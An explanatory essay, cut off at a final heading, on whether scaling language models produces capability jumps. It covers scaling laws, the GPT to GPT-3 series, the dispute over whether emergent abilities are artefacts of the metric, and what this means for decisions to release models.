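# Capability jumps from scaling language models, and what they mean for release decisions

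## The claim and the terms it uses

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts what comes next in a text. OpenAI, an American AI company, announced it on 14 February 2019 and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. In *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI (2019) described it as "a direct scale-up" of an earlier model, GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the training data. GPT-2 could write coherent text for a page or more, and it had a rudimentary ability to translate, summarise and answer questions, although nobody had trained it for any of these tasks.

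The next day Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, tried to explain why many specialists were unimpressed while almost everyone else was amazed. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) agreed with the specialists that the work contained "no real algorithmic leap" and was mainly a larger version of something the same team had published months before. But he thought they had missed the point, because OpenAI had demonstrated something "fundamentally qualitatively different" from earlier work.

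Together, his two judgements amount to the general claim that a developer can get new abilities out of a language model by making it larger, without inventing anything. But "larger" can mean at least three things, and "without inventing anything" can mean at least two. Evidence that settles one version of the claim often doesn't settle another.

### How a language model comes about

A language model processes text as tokens. A program first splits the text into these pieces, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. GPT-2's technical paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), reports a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. English web text averages roughly 1.4 tokens per word.

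For each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. This computation is a long series of multiplications and additions, and the adjustable numbers in it are the model's parameters. Model size is usually measured by the number of parameters. The full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion, and the smallest version has 117 million.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model starts with random parameters and predicts the next token at every position in a large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the true tokens more probable. Post-training covers everything later, such as instruction tuning, where the model learns from examples of requests and good answers, and reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards for successful output. OpenAI ran its main tests of GPT-2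 without any post-training, so the abilities it reported must have come from pretraining.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard estimate. For each token, each parameter requires about two operations to make the prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.

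The recipe is everything about training except its scale: the architecture, the objective, the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) and the kind of data. Some parts of the recipe matter much more than others. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth in their models by a factor of 40 and found that prediction quality barely changed if the parameter count stayed the same. But when they compared transformers, the architecture of the GPT models, with older LSTM networks trained on the same data, the LSTMs matched the transformers only on tokens near the start of a passage and did worse on later ones. So a result said to hold "regardless of architecture" usually holds only across transformers of different shapes.

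### Loss, perplexity and the scaling law

The standard measure of pretraining is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Suppose a text continues with the three tokens "on", "the" and "mat", and a model had given them probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, so the loss is their average, 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is exactly 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If a better model gives "mat" a probability of 1/2 and the other probabilities stay the same, the loss drops to 0.92 and the perplexity to about 2.5. Lower values are better for both measures. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

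Losses can be compared only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put GPT-3.5's log-perplexity at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He measured both on the company's own program code, so the figures shouldn't be compared with losses on web text. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also notes a concern that figures in the same series may not correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

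A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of parameters, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, when data and training time are ample, the loss follows

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13.

N leaves out the parameters that merely encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The constant N_c has no deeper meaning, since it changes with the tokeniser. The exponent carries the information. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, which is 0.84, a cut of about 16%. Worked through for three sizes, the formula gives:

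| Parameters | Loss (natural log, per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 2.74 | 15.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| 15 billion | 1.93 | 6.9 |

The last row extrapolates beyond the models in the fit. Each doubling of size cuts the loss by about 5%, in line with the "few percent" in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. The loss can't keep falling indefinitely, because even a perfect model couldn't fully predict text. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau in their own data, but they calculated that their equations contradict one another at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and so must fail by then.

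The formula predicts only loss. It gives 2.30 for a model the size of GPT-2, but we cannot work out from that number whether the model can write a coherent page of prose or a passable summary. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", just as the smooth growth of an economy does not show which technologies are behind it. Pachocki, with six more years of models to look at, similarly says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would arrive at which loss. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know what they will be.

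So people can accept the scaling law and still disagree about what larger models will be able to do. The sceptical essay *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* starts its account of the enthusiasts' case with the premise that more compute and data will keep lowering the loss. It predicted that the resulting models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. That prediction now looks wrong, since models produce research mathematics, although much of their ability comes from post-training as well as from a lower loss.

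A capability jump is a large rise in what a model can do compared with its predecessor, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. By Howard's description, GPT-2 was a capability jump. It is harder to determine whether any of its abilities were emergent, and his description isn't enough to settle that.

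### What "larger" can mean

In the narrowest sense, scaling means adding parameters and keeping everything else the same, including the data. "Size alone" refers only to this. The four versions of GPT-2, which range from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, come close to a clean test of size alone. Radford and colleagues trained all four on the same collection of web pages and tuned only the learning rate (the size of each correction to the parameters) separately for each.

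Size alone has a ceiling, which a later formula shows more clearly than Kaplan's. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the losses of more than 400 models to

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E represents the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. If N grows without limit while D is fixed, the second term approaches zero and the loss approaches E + B/D^β.

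Scaling in the fuller sense avoids that problem by increasing parameters, data and training compute together while keeping the training method fixed. Researchers at first disagreed about how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced much of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs on little data look worse than necessary. The corrected rule is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) rederives the rule and explains that the ratio barely changes as budgets grow because the fitted exponents α and β are nearly equal.

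Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their rule against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Their own model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and it did better on nearly every other test they tried. This result is evidence against the claim if "larger" means "more parameters", but it can count in the claim's favour if "larger" means scale in full. The comparison covers only one pair of large runs, as the team acknowledged, and Chinchilla also used a slightly different tokeniser and a better optimiser.

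That optimiser also matters for the broadest reading, that anything that lowers the pretraining loss leads to new abilities. Pachocki defends this version. He thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and most later steps draw them out. More parameters, more data and a cleverer architecture are then interchangeable, because each lowers the loss. A new optimiser that lowers the loss would count against the second reading, that scale suffices with a fixed recipe, but it fits the broadest one. A chart of falling losses therefore supports the second reading only if we also know how the developer lowered them.

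Pachocki himself points out a gap in the broad reading. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, drastically raises its capabilities without changing its pretraining loss.

### What "no new algorithms" can mean

Howard's remark was about a single step, from GPT to GPT-2. GPT-2 was mostly a scaled-up GPT, and the changes that Radford and colleagues list (a relocated normalisation step, different starting values, a longer context) are routine engineering adjustments. The claim that this step needed no new algorithm is modest and historical, and readers can check it by comparing how the two models were designed and trained.

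The far bolder claim is that no new algorithm will ever be needed. Its best-known statement is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argues that neural networks keep absorbing data and compute and show new abilities as they do. The strong form of the hypothesis requires one invention, an architecture that keeps improving with size, and holds that training ever larger networks then produces more sophisticated behaviour. GPT-2 could not have established this, and neither could a hundred scaling steps without a new algorithm, though they would make it more believable.

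The bold version of the claim does not fit recent history well. Developers have kept training larger models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also credits significant gains to new techniques that let a model spend more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. A defender could fairly reply that scale supplied the ability and the new technique brought it out, since by Pachocki's account GPT-4 could already make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, and this prompted OpenAI to train for it. The technique may also have helped without being indispensable, because a much larger model might have gained the same abilities without it, at a price nobody was willing to pay. That possibility makes the bold claim hard to refute, but also of limited use to anyone who has to plan around an actual budget.

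### Why the answer matters for release

A developer whose new model can do something unexpected can withhold the parameters, the method, or both. Anyone with the parameters can run the model immediately, and a developer that publishes them for anyone to download, a practice called open weights, cannot take them back. If the developer withholds them, others at least have to train their own model.

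How much a secret method adds to that depends on which version of the claim is true. If the step is just a scaled-up version of a published method, there is little to keep secret. Howard went further and argued that the hard part in technology is usually showing that something can be done, so the announcement alone gives away much of what matters. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's dataset, training code and parameters, but conceded in the same post that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the result. It hoped to limit who would do so at first and to gain time for discussion.

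The barrier for everyone else is then mostly money. Howard guessed a cost of about $100,000 for GPT-2. The cost rises steeply with each increase in scale because data has to grow along with parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a well-balanced model with a trillion parameters would need some 21 trillion tokens and more than 200 times the compute used to train Gopher. Such costs keep out small groups but do little to stop a government or a large company.

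If better algorithms account for much of the progress, keeping them secret is more valuable. A developer with an unpublished method that reaches the same loss with half the compute spends half as much on compute as a rival that hasn't found it. Whatever drives the progress, a developer can use the scaling law to forecast its next model's loss fairly well before paying to train it, but will usually have to build and test the model to find out what capabilities it would be releasing.

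## From GPT to GPT-3: one recipe enlarged twice

Between 2018 and 2020 OpenAI trained GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, three language models of much the same design. GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters as GPT. Nobody planned the series as an experiment, and several things besides size changed at each step. However, OpenAI also trained smaller versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the same text as the full models. Comparing versions within one generation shows the effect of size better than comparing one generation with the next.

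### What changed at each step

OpenAI built the first GPT as a starting point for further training. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained it on books and then fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on labelled examples, separately for each task. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of the 12 tasks they tried. The GPT-2 team left out fine-tuning, and so did Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3.

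| | GPT | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 48 | 96 |
| Longest input (tokens) | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Training text | Over 7,000 unpublished books | 8 million web documents (40 GB) | Filtered web crawl, linked web pages, books, Wikipedia |
| Passes over the text | 100 | Not stated | 0.4 to 3.4, depending on the source |
| Stated changes of recipe | – | Relocated normalisation, new starting values, larger vocabulary | Sparse attention in alternate layers |
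| Main test | After fine-tuning | From a prompt alone | From a prompt alone |

GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are all transformers with the same pretraining objective. Brown and colleagues describe their approach to GPT-3 as GPT-2's with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model, the data and the length of training. The only architectural change they report is to attention, which relates each token to earlier ones. In alternate layers of GPT-3, attention covers only part of the preceding text.

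The training text changed much more than the architecture. GPT learned from long stretches of continuous prose in genres such as fantasy and romance. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues built a new collection, WebText, from pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had voted up. They left out Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. GPT-3's training data included Wikipedia again, along with two collections of books, and 60% of the training examples came from Common Crawl, a large archive of the web.

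GPT-2's new abilities probably came partly from the change in training text from novels to web pages, not from size alone. Web pages contain more factual questions with answers than novels do, and more sentences printed next to their translations.

The tenfold increase in data from GPT to GPT-2 counts only distinct text. GPT went through its books 100 times, and the GPT-2 paper doesn't give the length of training, so we can't work out from the two papers how much text each model processed or how much compute each used. When Howard priced a copy of GPT-2, he assumed that longer training and faster code would cancel out.

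### GPT-2 without training on the task

Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough language model would begin to learn tasks nobody had trained it for, because doing so would lower its loss on next-token prediction. Web pages contain many worked examples of such tasks. One page in WebText quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum", and others print a French sentence followed by its English meaning. A model that can translate will predict the next token on these pages more accurately. Formally, a translation system estimates P(output | input, task). In running text, the input and some hint of the task often come before the output, so next-token prediction already includes the translation problem.

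They tested this zero-shot, by which they meant without any training on the task. They gave the model only a prompt, a piece of text to continue.

GPT-2's best result was in reading comprehension. On CoQA, a set of conversations about short documents, it scored 55 F1 (a measure of word overlap between an answer and the reference answer), compared with 89 for humans. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. The team noticed that it often used a crude shortcut, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

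LAMBADA tests whether a model can use long-range context to predict the last word of a passage, which people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess. GPT-2 got 52.7% right, against 19% for earlier language models. Many of its errors were words that could continue the sentence but not end it, and filtering out very common words raised the score to 63.2%. The four sizes of GPT-2, from smallest to largest, scored 46.0%, 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2%. Each doubling of size added about six points at the bottom of the range and three at the top.

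Much of the advance on LAMBADA didn't require 1.5 billion parameters. The first of those four scores belongs to the smallest GPT-2, which is as large as GPT, and it is far above 19% even if we subtract the ten points or so that the filter added to the full model's score.

Question answering depended more clearly on size. The full GPT-2 model correctly answered 4.1% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions set, 5.3 times as many as the smallest model, which did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer to each type of question. Systems that could look up information scored between 30% and 50%. The probabilities GPT-2 assigned to its answers were a fair guide to their accuracy. It was right 63% of the time on the 1% of questions where it gave its answer the highest probability.

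GPT-2 translated poorly, but surprisingly well given how little French it had seen. From French to English it scored 11.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while the best system that had also learned without translated pairs scored 33.5. From English to French it scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. The team had tried to remove all non-English pages from WebText, leaving only about 10 MB of French, roughly 500 times less than systems trained without translated pairs normally use.

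GPT-2's summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, 21.4 against 21.0 on an average of three overlap measures. The team prompted each summary by adding "TL;DR:" (an internet abbreviation that often introduces a summary) after the article. Without that hint the score fell to 15.0, so the prompt did change what the model was doing, even though the summaries were still poor.

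GPT had shown early signs of the same thing. In the GPT paper, Radford and colleagues tried a few tasks before any fine-tuning. To judge whether a film review was favourable, for example, they added the word "very" to it and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. These methods worked better as pretraining went on. The tests differ between the two papers, though, so we can't measure how much GPT-2 improved on GPT without fine-tuning, or how much of the improvement came from model size and how much from training text.

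### GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions

Brown and colleagues distinguished three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. The model's parameters don't change in any of the three. GPT-2's translation and question-answering tests were few-shot by these stricter definitions, since their prompts contained example pairs.

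OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens from the same data mixture. The few-shot scores below are the percentages of correct answers on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and LAMBADA.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10^20 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 22.0 |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10^20 | 4.5 | 16.3 | 40.4 |
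| 760 million | 1.4 × 10^21 | 7.9 | 26.5 | 63.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 9.7 | 32.1 | 57.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 13.2 | 42.3 | 78.1 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 17.0 | 51.6 | 79.1 |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 21.0 | 57.5 | 81.3 |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 29.9 | 71.2 | 86.4 |

On the two question-answering sets, each larger model scores higher than the one before. Scores on LAMBADA improve less steadily with size, and the effect of worked examples there also depends on size. Compared with zero-shot results, worked examples lowered the smallest model's score by about 20 points and raised the largest model's by 10.

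Arithmetic looks quite different. The team wrote ten tests of 2,000 random problems each, phrased as ordinary questions ("What is 48 plus 76?"), and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right, a rule whose effect on the results researchers have since disputed. These are the few-shot scores of the two largest models:

| Problem | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | About half | 100% |
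| Two-digit subtraction | About half | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | Under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | Under 10% | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | Under 10% | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | Under 10% | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | Under 10% | 29.2% |
| Three one-digit numbers, two operations | Under 10% | 21.3% |

The full model did better on these problems with no examples than any smaller version did with many. Examples still helped it, and its accuracy on four-digit addition rose from 4.0% with none to 14.0% with one and 25.5% with many.

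A larger model can memorise more, so Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, but the model often failed to carry a one, which also suggests it was calculating rather than recalling answers. Memorisation is a more serious concern for the published benchmarks, because a bug had left some test questions in the training text and retraining would have cost too much. The team removed every suspect question and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. Most results barely changed, and the team marked two as doubtful.

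The team also asked about 80 people per model to distinguish short news articles written by the model from real ones. Their accuracy fell from 76% for the smallest model to 52% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%, though it sometimes rose from one model size to the next. Generating news articles is closer than arithmetic to the misuse OpenAI feared when it withheld GPT-2.

Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 still lacked some abilities. No version could reverse the letters of a word, and the full model scored at chance (49.4%) when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. On the hardest round of ANLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, every smaller version scored at chance (about 33%) and the full model scored 40%. Targeted training could also raise scores without a larger model. T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters,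 scored 36.6% on Natural Questions after training aimed at such questions, well above GPT-3's 29.9%. Brown and colleagues expected that enlarging pure next-token predictors would eventually hit limits, and suggested adding reinforcement learning, objectives learned from people, and images.

### What such a series can establish

The GPT-3 family gives much stronger evidence for the effect of size than the step from GPT to GPT-2. All eight models have the same architecture, training text, number of training tokens and tests, so these factors can't explain why one model adds three-digit numbers and another doesn't. We can therefore attribute the ability to the larger size with some confidence. The four versions of GPT-2 allow the same comparison, but the largest is only 13 times the size of the smallest, compared with 1,400 times in the GPT-3 family.

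Comparisons between GPT-2 and GPT-3 can't isolate the effect of size, because the training also changed. The 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 is slightly smaller than GPT-2, yet it scored 9.7% on Natural Questions to GPT-2's 4.1% when both were given examples in the prompt. The tests differed in detail, but the obvious explanations are the longer training and the addition of Wikipedia, which the questions draw on, to the training data. GPT-3 also reached 39.2 BLEU in French-to-English translation, more than three times GPT-2's score, but OpenAI had deliberately let more foreign text into its training data.

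Even within the family, "larger" combines parameters and training compute, because training more parameters on the same text takes more compute. The full model used about 14 times the compute of the 13-billion-parameter one on the same 300 billion tokens. OpenAI could have used that compute to train the 13-billion model on about 4 trillion tokens, and it might have learned to add as well. Chinchilla later outperformed Gopher with fewer parameters and more text, which makes this a real possibility. The full GPT-3 had only 1.7 training tokens per parameter, far below the 20 recommended by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, while its smallest version had 2,400. The family therefore doesn't show how many parameters three-digit addition needs, only that 13 billion were too few with this text and this amount of training.

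The models also differed in smaller ways besides size. The larger ones used lower learning rates and bigger batches, so the smallest model received roughly 600,000 parameter updates and the largest about 100,000. OpenAI also reports only one model of each size, so there is no way to judge how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated. A difference of a few points could be luck, but a rise from under 10% to 80% is hard to explain that way.

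There was no sign of the rise in the loss, which Brown and colleagues found stayed close to the predicted power law over another hundredfold increase in compute. It is unclear from the results whether the rise was sudden, because the model sizes are unevenly spaced. Each model up to the seventh is two or three times as large as the one before, but the eighth is more than 13 times as large as the seventh. On TriviaQA, that last step brings the largest gain between neighboring models, nearly 14 points, but the smallest gain per doubling of size. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose by at least 70 points over the same step. There is no model in between to show whether it climbed by nearly 20 points with every doubling or stayed near zero up to 100 billion parameters and then rose sharply.

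## Benchmark scores across model sizes, and the dispute over how they are measured

Three-digit addition is one of many abilities that have seemed to appear suddenly in larger models. Wei, Tay and colleagues gave "emergent ability" its standard definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) and collected examples from several model families. They looked for scores that stayed near the level of random guessing as scale increased, then rose well above it. Anyone extrapolating from the flat scores would predict no improvement.

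### Where scores leave chance

Besides GPT-3, the team used LaMDA and PaLM from Google, and Gopher and Chinchilla from its sister company DeepMind. They measured scale mainly by training compute. In the table, the arithmetic test combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. In Word in Context, the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

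| Test | Family | Last model before the rise | First model clearly above chance | Increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 1.9 times |
| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 5 times |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7 billion | 280 billion | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7 billion | 70 billion | 66 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 times |

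These rises look similar on a chart, but they span very different ranges of compute. GPT-3's arithmetic accuracy rose above chance within a doubling of compute. Chinchilla's rise on MMLU could have happened anywhere in a 66-fold range, because the comparison includes no Chinchilla model between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

Deciding where a score rises above chance is also partly a matter of judgement. Wei and colleagues credit the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 with three-digit addition, though it solved fewer than 10% of OpenAI's problems. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a summary of the same work, describes performance on multi-digit addition as flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters.

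The Word in Context result is good evidence for the effect of scale. GPT-3 had scored at chance on this test, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was the model's design, which reads text in one direction only. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM kept the one-directional design and still rose above chance at 540 billion parameters. Google trained all three PaLM models on the same number of tokens, so the 62-billion and 540-billion parameter versions differ mostly in size and the compute that goes with it.

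### BIG-bench and the list of 137

Many of the reported cases come from BIG-bench, a collection of tests that Srivastava and colleagues published in 2022. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* counts 450 contributing researchers and 204 tasks. Scores rose smoothly with model size on most tasks, but on others they stayed near zero and then jumped, which the contributors called "breakthrough" behaviour. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the contributors, adds that scores improved gradually on tasks relying on knowledge or memorisation. Breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or components, or with brittle metrics, so the contributors suspected from the start that the scoring contributed to the jumps.

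The project also put a number on the difference. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the two formulas:

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. I is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and is negative if the smaller model has the higher score. Suppose five models score 2, 19, 36, 53 and 70. Every step is 17 and I is 68, so linearity and breakthroughness both equal 4. If the scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 70 instead, linearity falls to about 2 and breakthroughness rises to 69. Neither formula accounts for the models' sizes, so a missing model in the middle of a series can produce a high breakthroughness, as can a real acceleration.

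Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They counted 58 tasks that improve smoothly, 67 that are emergent, 45 on which no model beat chance and 40 that fit none of these groups. PaLM models were the first to beat chance on 42 of the 67 emergent tasks. These counts do not fit the description "mostly smooth", so whether improvement on BIG-bench looks smooth depends on who classifies the tasks and which models they include.

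*137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a later list by the same lead author, Wei, adds 51 MMLU subjects to the 67 BIG-bench tasks, along with seven tasks from other papers and 12 techniques that help only models above a certain size. One of these techniques is chain-of-thought prompting, which improved LaMDA's answers to mathematical word problems only at 68 billion parameters and above. Almost a third of the list depends on a single pair of models, so it provides less independent evidence than 137 separate findings would. 44 of the MMLU subjects are included because the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla beat chance on them and the 7-billion one didn't.

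### The argument that the metric produces the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues instead that models improve smoothly on these tasks, and that the improvement looks sudden because of how researchers score it.

They start from the scaling law. If the loss on each token falls smoothly as models grow, the probability p of producing the correct token rises smoothly too, since p = e^(−loss). Suppose a task requires L correct tokens in a row and one wrong token means failure. If errors are independent, the chance of success is p^L. For a task of ten tokens, this gives:

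| Accuracy per token | All ten correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

If an answer is ten tokens long and errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80 adds about 10 points to the success rate, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 55. A chart of complete successes therefore shows a flat line and then a steep climb, while a chart of wrong tokens shows steady progress. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent, but the approximation produces curves much like the published ones.

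Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way. The usual rule gives full credit if the model assigns the correct option a higher probability than any other, and no credit otherwise. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 0.30 to 0.49 still scores zero, but at 0.51 it gets full marks. The Brier score is a continuous alternative. With two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so lower is better. In this example, it falls from 0.49 to 0.26 before the usual score changes, and then to 0.24 when the model gets full marks.

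A small test can make a model that rarely succeeds at a task look as if it never does. A model with a true success rate of 0.6% will get every question wrong on a 100-question test more than half the time. This is more of a concern for a 32-question BIG-bench task on logical arguments, which Wei and colleagues count as emergent, than for OpenAI's much larger arithmetic tests.

### Three tests of the argument

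Schaeffer and colleagues first rescored GPT-3 on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They tested the four sizes OpenAI offered to outside users at the time, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When only fully correct answers counted, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump at larger sizes. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, performance improved gradually with size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model gave fully correct answers more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

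Four models give little basis for judging whether a curve is smooth, especially when the largest is 26 times the size of the next. But a rough version of the same correction also works on OpenAI's published scores. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the accuracy on three-digit addition as 1% at about 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, these scores correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. That is a gain of 22 points for the first doubling in size and about 13 points per doubling after that, so with partial credit the last step is no steeper than the one before. The improvement is still large, but the metric and the lack of intermediate model sizes can explain why it looks sudden.

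The second test was a survey of BIG-bench. Using the breakthroughness formula, the team found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-made list, emergence appeared under four metrics, and two of them accounted for more than 92% of the cases. These two were the all-or-nothing multiple-choice score and exact string match, which requires the output to match the target completely. The team argued that if emergence were a property of the models, it should appear under every reasonable metric. The 92% figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-bench tasks that use these two metrics, since they are the obvious way to score fixed options and short answers. The team also ran a more direct check that avoids this problem. They took tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under the multiple-choice score and rescored them with the Brier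 score, and the jumps disappeared.

They also warned about the number of comparisons. With more than 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some curves will jump by luck. (They put the number of combinations at around a million, though those figures multiply to about 88,000.)

For the third test, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly. When they instead scored the networks by the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the larger networks suddenly seemed able to reconstruct images. They got similar curves from networks that read handwritten characters when they gave credit only if the network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments prove that a metric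 can create a jump by itself, but not that this happened in any particular language model.

In their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues accept that language models may have real emergent abilities and claim only that some reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage exists only because of "the programmers' choice of metric".

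### How much the metric explains

Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-bench tasks, LaMDA's loss on the correct answers fell as the models grew, even among small models that scored at chance. This supports Schaeffer's account, because it shows progress that didn't appear in the scores. However, on the three tasks where the model writes its own answer, the loss also began to fall faster at about the size where scores began to rise sharply.

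They also tried scores that give partial credit, such as the overlap measures BLEU and ROUGE, and still saw jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good answer. In their simulations, both measures also changed sharply when the error rate per token changed only slightly, so this kind of partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth curve.

But that answer doesn't cover cases where the loss itself bends. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied to the sceptics with the example of transcribing words from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss has a large kink that would be hard to predict. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports something similar for six breakthrough tasks from BIG-bench. In models of 30 and 175 billion parameters, the perplexity gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen at the same point in training as accuracy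 began to rise.

More recent work also finds that metrics explain part of the phenomenon. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, accepts that some reported abilities appear or disappear depending on the metric, but cites sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tracked the probability of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones, and found that performance on its own test suite switched abruptly back and forth during pretraining, while scores on ten common datasets remained stable. Much of this newer evidence follows one model through training, so it shows that sudden learning happens, but not how often performance jumps between a smaller model and a larger one.

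### When only complete success counts

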